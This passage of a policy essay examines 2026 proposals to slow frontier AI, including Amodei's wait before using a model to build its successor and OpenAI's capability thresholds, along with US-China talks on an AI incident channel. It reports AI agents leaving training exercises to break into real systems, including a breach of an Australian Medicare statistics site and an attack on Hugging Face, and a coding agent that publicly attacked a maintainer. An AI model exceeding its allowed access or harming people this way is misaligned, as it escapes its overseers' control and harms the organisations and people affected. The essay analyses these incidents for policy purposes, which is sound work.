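He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, though Anthropic might lose much less if its rivals were slowed by problems of their own.

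The essay also set out five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed auditors, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles were to limit recursive self-improvement and to deliberately slow the most powerful models. To limit self-improvement, Amodei proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial version of this rule.

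A fixed wait slows a company most when its models are improving fastest. If a company produces a new model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to the cycle and a 90-day wait at most 75%. If AI later shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same waits add at most 47% and 300%. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, and the arithmetic supports the comparison. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

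A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. OpenAI wants to limit how far a model's intelligence can exceed that of people, and to require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

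To measure intelligence, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N pieces and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N before seeing each one, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every piece a probability of 1/8 would score 8, and a lower score is better. But the score depends on how a company divides the text. Suppose two companies' models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 2³⁰. If one company cuts the passage into 10 pieces and the other into 15, their models score 8 and 4, although both predicted the passage equally well.

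Companies could agree on a common way to divide the text, but other problems would remain. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an attack without coming closer to the limit. OpenAI promised to publish its own scores, but outsiders cannot check the internal code it uses to calculate them.

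### Fear, pressure and commercial interest

OpenAI and Anthropic had both argued for outside control of AI before the July attack, so the attack cannot explain those proposals. On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) described their plans for AI in *Built for broad benefit*. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that they called for an international body able to slow development if necessary. That same month, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough for some risks, and asked for mandatory testing and government power to restrict dangerous models.

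The attack can help explain what changed afterwards. The two companies paused work they would otherwise have continued, and Amodei came to think that slowing AI was worthwhile. He cites the attack as a reason, though he has an interest in presenting his change of mind as a response to evidence. His other reason, the growing speed of AI research, might have been enough by itself.

Which companies held back is a better clue than the essays. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work soon after their own agents had misbehaved. Companies mostly responded to incidents elsewhere with statements of support. Google's Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, but his company kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Close calls seem to have restrained mainly the companies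 that had them, which had something to fix.

Anthropic's six-week delay does not fit this pattern. Amodei denied that an incident prompted it, which suggests that a company can hold back without a new scare. But he had already named the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for slowing down, so the attack may have influenced the delay indirectly, and the summer's events may have changed what Anthropic considered safe enough.

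Staff also put pressure on the companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned shortly before Amodei's first essay and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The essay's timing fits his resignation better than it fits the July attack, which was by then two months old. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Employees can also influence rival companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

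Investors had mixed effects on restraint. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, and The Week's *Anthropic* collects warnings that shareholders will push it to put growth ahead of safety. The company had told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Official inquiries into both companies also gave them reason to show restraint.

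Critics suspect Anthropic of using its training delay as marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus disclosed the delay of more than a month as a risk to investors five weeks before Amodei presented it as an act of responsibility. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his first essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

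A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did delay something. It may also have wanted credit for the delay, since a reputation for caution helps it recruit and win cautious customers. But it could have gained much of that benefit from the evaluators without postponing its next model, so commercial interest explains the publicity around the delay better than the delay itself. OpenAI's September pause is even harder to explain as marketing, because it drew attention to a failure.

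### Regulatory capture, competition law and acting alone

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic uses fear to win rules that would burden its competitors. In October 2025, long before the July attack, he accused the company of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In August 2026 he said that compulsory testing would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him arguing that new models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead.

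Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, answered the original charge by saying that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say. Even if they do, a sincere company can still benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The economist Alex Tabarrok has a better answer. He says capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry.

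Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company that wanted weak federal rules as a shield would ask for the opposite. The wait before using a new model for research would hold back the leading company most, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. Compulsory audits are more open to Sacks's objection, since a large company can pay for them more easily than a small one. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws, so it is reasonable to judge the company by the bills it supports.

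Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length in the November essay about keeping AI under control but not at all about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would not address this, because they would watch the companies rather than the officials.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back alone, but not that it will do so when the delay is long and a rival is about to overtake it. OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In 2025 it changed its rules so that it could relax its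 safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

Competition law stands in the way of joint limits, so Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before addressing safety. He is right that companies need neither to use evaluators or to pause on their own. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for grading the severity of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which doesn't limit any company's output. But companies would need an exemption to agree on a limit to the pace of development, unless the government imposed it.

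### What rivals must match and outsiders can check

None of the pauses depended on rivals doing the same. Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait are also unilateral, as is each company's decision to admit evaluators, though OpenAI made its promise only after Anthropic had. Common limits on the pace of progress, such as OpenAI's capability thresholds, depend on other developers adopting them. OpenAI's essay specifies neither a verifier nor a penalty for breaking the rules. Amodei would have the government verify compliance and penalize violations, so his version depends on Congress.

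Outsiders can check very little of what the companies have already done. They did not see Anthropic's original November date for pretraining and will not see the work begin in January. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from its 14-day rule. A rival would have to take Amodei's word that Anthropic is holding back before it could reciprocate.

The difficulty would be greater between countries. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missile launchers, whereas a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The article also describes a theoretical model in which the leading country pauses and the one behind sprints to catch up. In that model, the sprint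 ends when the second country comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is restricted. If the model is right, telling rivals about near misses may do more for restraint than chip controls, which take up far more of Amodei's essay.

Embedded evaluators come closest to a real check, because they could see training plans, test results and the faults that a company would rather leave out of its reports. By October Anthropic had begun letting outsiders evaluate its latest model before release, according to Observer. But thezvi finds that the developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Unlike the nuclear utilities that admitted one another's inspectors, AI companies compete for the same customers, so what an evaluator learns about how Anthropic trains its models would be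 very valuable to OpenAI.

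## June–December 2026: governments after the incidents

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website covering the country's public health insurance scheme. The model was in an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only months later, and a parliamentary hearing followed.

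The health statistics store probably held little that could do grave harm, so the breach itself was mild, but the delay in giving notice was more worrying. If an Australian official had spotted the intruder in June, they could not have known whether it belonged to a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an American company running a test. Prompt notice might also have helped other developers, because in July models again went from an exercise into real systems, on a far larger scale.

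In Washington, the companies faced two inquiries. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The attack did prompt Senator Josh Hawley to open the other inquiry, into OpenAI, in September. Inquiries can embarrass a company or lead to penalties, but they do not settle what a government should do when a foreign company's agent turns up in its systems. The United States and China began to discuss that problem in September.

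### Two accounts of the September agreement

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, a few days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place within their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

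The two governments announced the results at the end of Xi's visit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Stan quotes, describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. It also announces a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes both but uses the term artificial intelligence throughout and puts the next round in November.

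The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This is probably a difference of style, because Trump's officials use the new term for AI in general. It would matter if either government later read the name literally, because a channel reserved for superintelligent systems would not have covered the agents that got into Hugging Face and the Medicare site, which were far from superintelligent.

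Both texts commit the two countries to talk but don't limit what they may build. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

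Bessent discussed the dialogue again on 10 November, six weeks after the summit, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from new risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. By his account, the two countries were still setting up a direct line that would let either promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident.

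Bessent also wanted to use the coming summit in Shenzhen to compare how the United States and China test large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). EconoTimes adds that he expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Checks before release can be useful, but they would come too late to prevent events like those of June and July, which happened while the models were still being trained or tested.

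### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. Bessent was leading the talks on shared AI risks while his department, the Treasury, worked to slow China's AI industry.

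On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about military AI. He described it once as meaning that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and once as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes the second version.

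The first version would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's automatic defences firing at a missile. The second would allow both, provided a person had approved the operation at the start. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance.

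The understanding also did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Xi's more general remark to Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's words, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. Both governments had clearly affirmed the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, but it is much easier to deny.

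Human involvement may also mean little in practice. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike has little chance to notice that the machine is wrong. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

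Trump took several positions on AI that week. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology. Soon afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day, at the White House, he said that the problem with super intelligence (SI) was that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump but notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would work on them. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

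These statements can be reconciled, because Trump rejects rules written by many countries but accepts the idea of rules agreed between himself and Xi. A British call for a global pact on human control of AI conflicts with his rejection of multilateral rules, although its aim is close to what Xi and Bessent described.

### The round planned for November

The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the presidents' summit in Shenzhen. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and that officials were preparing the agenda and list of participants through the trade consultations. Three days before that date, Caixin still said only that the round was due in November. It remains unclear whether the round took place on the 27th or settled anything, so it can't yet count as evidence for or against cooperation.

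Expectations for it were modest. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Other experts thought an exchange of information about recent incidents would count as success. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

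The US and Chinese armed forces hold separate talks about crises in general rather than AI. Defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they recognised the need for practical ways to communicate and discussed additional channels, but that the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry had said on 26 September that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum on the subject.

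The two defence ministers had agreed to set up military channels in October 2025, and AI agents were not the original reason for that effort. The agreement is relevant because a misunderstood AI incident would do the most damage during a military crisis, and because China cut off several military channels in 2022 in protest over Taiwan.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, which may give it some protection, since those consultations had reached their eighth round by September despite repeated disputes. But trade now also causes disputes about AI. China threatened countermeasures against the chip restrictions of 16 November, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the incident channel could still be useful when tension is high, if the two sides can protect the sensitive information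 they share through it.

### What would trigger a warning

Governments can set up a hotline with less agreement than arms control requires. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow had no list of qualifying emergencies, and the two heads of government could decide for themselves when to use it. But an AI incident will usually start inside a company, and somebody has to decide whether it is serious enough to tell a foreign rival.

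Public documents do not show who would make that decision. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government has named the officials who would run the channel, said what counts as an incident or explained what the recipient of a warning should do. When the White House announced the agreement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it lacked a threshold for incidents. Almost two months later, EconoTimes found the threshold still missing.

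Experts disagree on where to set the threshold for a warning. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would lead to a warning under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's, which would also exclude most near misses.

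The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested in 2026 show what a more exact threshold would have to specify. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. The table applies the criteria to the Medicare breach. Gomez and colleagues did not assess the breach, so the answers in the last column are open to argument.

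| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the event? | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of event, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable, since the model went where it should not have gone |
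| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent events? | Probably |
| 5. Harm | Is there harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Nothing close to severe |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? | It crossed a border, but OpenAI could presumably stop the model alone |
| 7. Permanence | Does lasting damage in one country affect others? | None known |
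| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape expose a fault that affects other systems or countries? | Yes, if it counts as a narrow escape |

The result depends mainly on the third criterion. If a model counts as out of its developer's control when it leaves its exercise and enters a foreign government's system, the breach should be escalated immediately, whatever harm it did. Gomez and colleagues seem to read the criterion more narrowly. One of their test cases was an AI coding agent that researched a software maintainer and publicly attacked him after he rejected its work. They classified the case as loss of control but assigned it only an alert. By that precedent, Australia should have received an alert in June.

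Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations since April, and OpenAI agents had been editing the German wiki since May. In June, no outsider could have seen the pattern that the fourth criterion tests for, because the companies had not yet disclosed these events. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a test for patterns needs data from several developers, since each company would otherwise treat its own escape as an isolated fault.

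The order of the questions matters too. The criteria excluded the alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the assessor never reached the question about near misses. In an emergency, the two governments may learn the cause last, so a channel that opened only after investigators had established it would stay closed in the hours when it was needed most. The criteria also excluded a case of military targeting, because existing laws commonly exclude military AI. Gomez and colleagues don't propose such an exclusion, and Washington and Beijing would be unwise to adopt one, since a mistake involving a military system could start a war.

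Eight criteria may be too many for two rivals in a hurry. Gomez and colleagues drew the third from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. A similar short list of AI incidents that must always be reported would leave less room for argument. It might include any unauthorised entry by an agent into the other country's government, power, hospital or military systems. The 1988 agreement on missile launches similarly requires notice of every launch, so no one has to judge whether a particular launch looks alarming.

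Numerical thresholds can help with less dramatic events. European rules for banks and other financial firms use measures such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000. These thresholds are easy to apply because a bank can count its clients. They would not capture most near misses, which by definition cause little measurable harm.

### Why governments need to hear from companies first

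Triolo argues that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. A requirement is needed, according to Gomez and colleagues, because the developer usually sees the danger first and has the least incentive to tell anyone. American rules do not yet ensure such reporting. California officials put the Hugging Face breach below their reporting threshold, and the federal guidance from October and the White House accord are both voluntary.

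A made-up case shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent built on an American model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, and that Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington would give notice of 90% of accidents if it knew of them all. It would also send a false notice in 30% of attacks, to disguise them. Beijing can then learn a good deal from what it hears:

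| | Chance of an attack if Washington gives notice | Chance of an attack if Washington is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report every accident | 25% | 88% |
| Companies report half of their accidents | 40% | 56% |

In the second row, Washington can report only 45% of accidents because it never learns of the others. The channel then hardly changes Beijing's view in either direction, even if the line itself works perfectly.

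The drawback of the first row is that once Beijing expects a warning, silence looks like guilt, so the occasional accident that nobody noticed becomes more dangerous than it would have been without the channel. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche makes the related argument that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. An agreement would therefore have to define what silence means, for example by allowing either side to ask a question and requiring the other to answer within an hour.

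Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks with AI. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because investigators can rarely establish it in the first hours. That is right for the country that suffers the intrusion, which can't wait to learn what was intended. Sisson's distinction is right for the country that caused it, since that country may know very well what it intended, and its main reason to call is to say that it meant no attack.

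### How much the incidents contributed

Some of this was under discussion before July. Biden and Xi had made their statement on nuclear weapons in 2024. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in the military use of AI. Neither had passed by late November. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the Beijing and Washington summits, but doesn't say which summit produced it. If it was Beijing, the idea of talking about AI risks predated the July attack, and the incidents could have prompted at most the channel for warnings.

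Bessent's September remarks are better evidence that they did supply it. Explaining the new dialogue to CNBC, he named runaway agents first among the risks on which he wanted a common understanding with China, ahead of non-state actors. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* also reports that he blamed OpenAI's management, rather than "a group of agents", for the Hugging Face attack in July, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. He clearly had the attack in mind, but he treated it as one company's failure and left restraint to the companies.

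By November Bessent was emphasising the race with China more. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. Officials can hold both views, since a company might fix its faults without losing its lead. But a company that followed his September suggestion would weaken the defence he described in November.

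Trump's change of tone has other possible causes. KJZZ connects it with a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. It also reports that voters of both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres in the midterm elections, in which Trump's party lost seats. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, was demanding that Congress "pause advanced AI development with urgency". These pressures fit the timing of Trump's November remarks better than an attack in July does. The pattern also resembles Knopf's findings on protest and nuclear weapons, since public alarm changed what the president talked about but not yet what he was prepared to limit.

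China's motives are harder to see. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing regards Trump as its best hope of stopping further chip restrictions, which gives it a reason to keep him friendly. A dialogue on AI is an easy way to do that, and Xi would have had this reason to hold one even if no agent had escaped. He may also be worried about runaway agents, but nothing the Chinese government published about the talks refers to the American incidents.

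Neither government gave up anything it was known to want, and neither agreed to slow its developers, delay a model, drop a military programme or accept inspectors. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. China went on building its own chip industry and, by Bessent's account, bought few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy. A channel for warnings is a confidence-building measure, so it can be worthwhile without such concessions, and the military notification agreements that lasted longest also demanded little. But talks that produced no concessions are not evidence that near misses make governments hold back.

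The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 did more harm than the Hugging Face attack, but the two governments set up no channel after it. Anthropic had accused China of sponsoring the hackers, so a conversation would have begun with a denial. In July 2026 an American company's agents attacked another company without any state's instructions, so Beijing could discuss the danger without admitting fault. The comparison is imperfect because relations had also changed between the two events, with four meetings between Trump and Xi held or planned in 2026. But it suggests that rivals find it easier to talk about an accident than about a deliberate attack.
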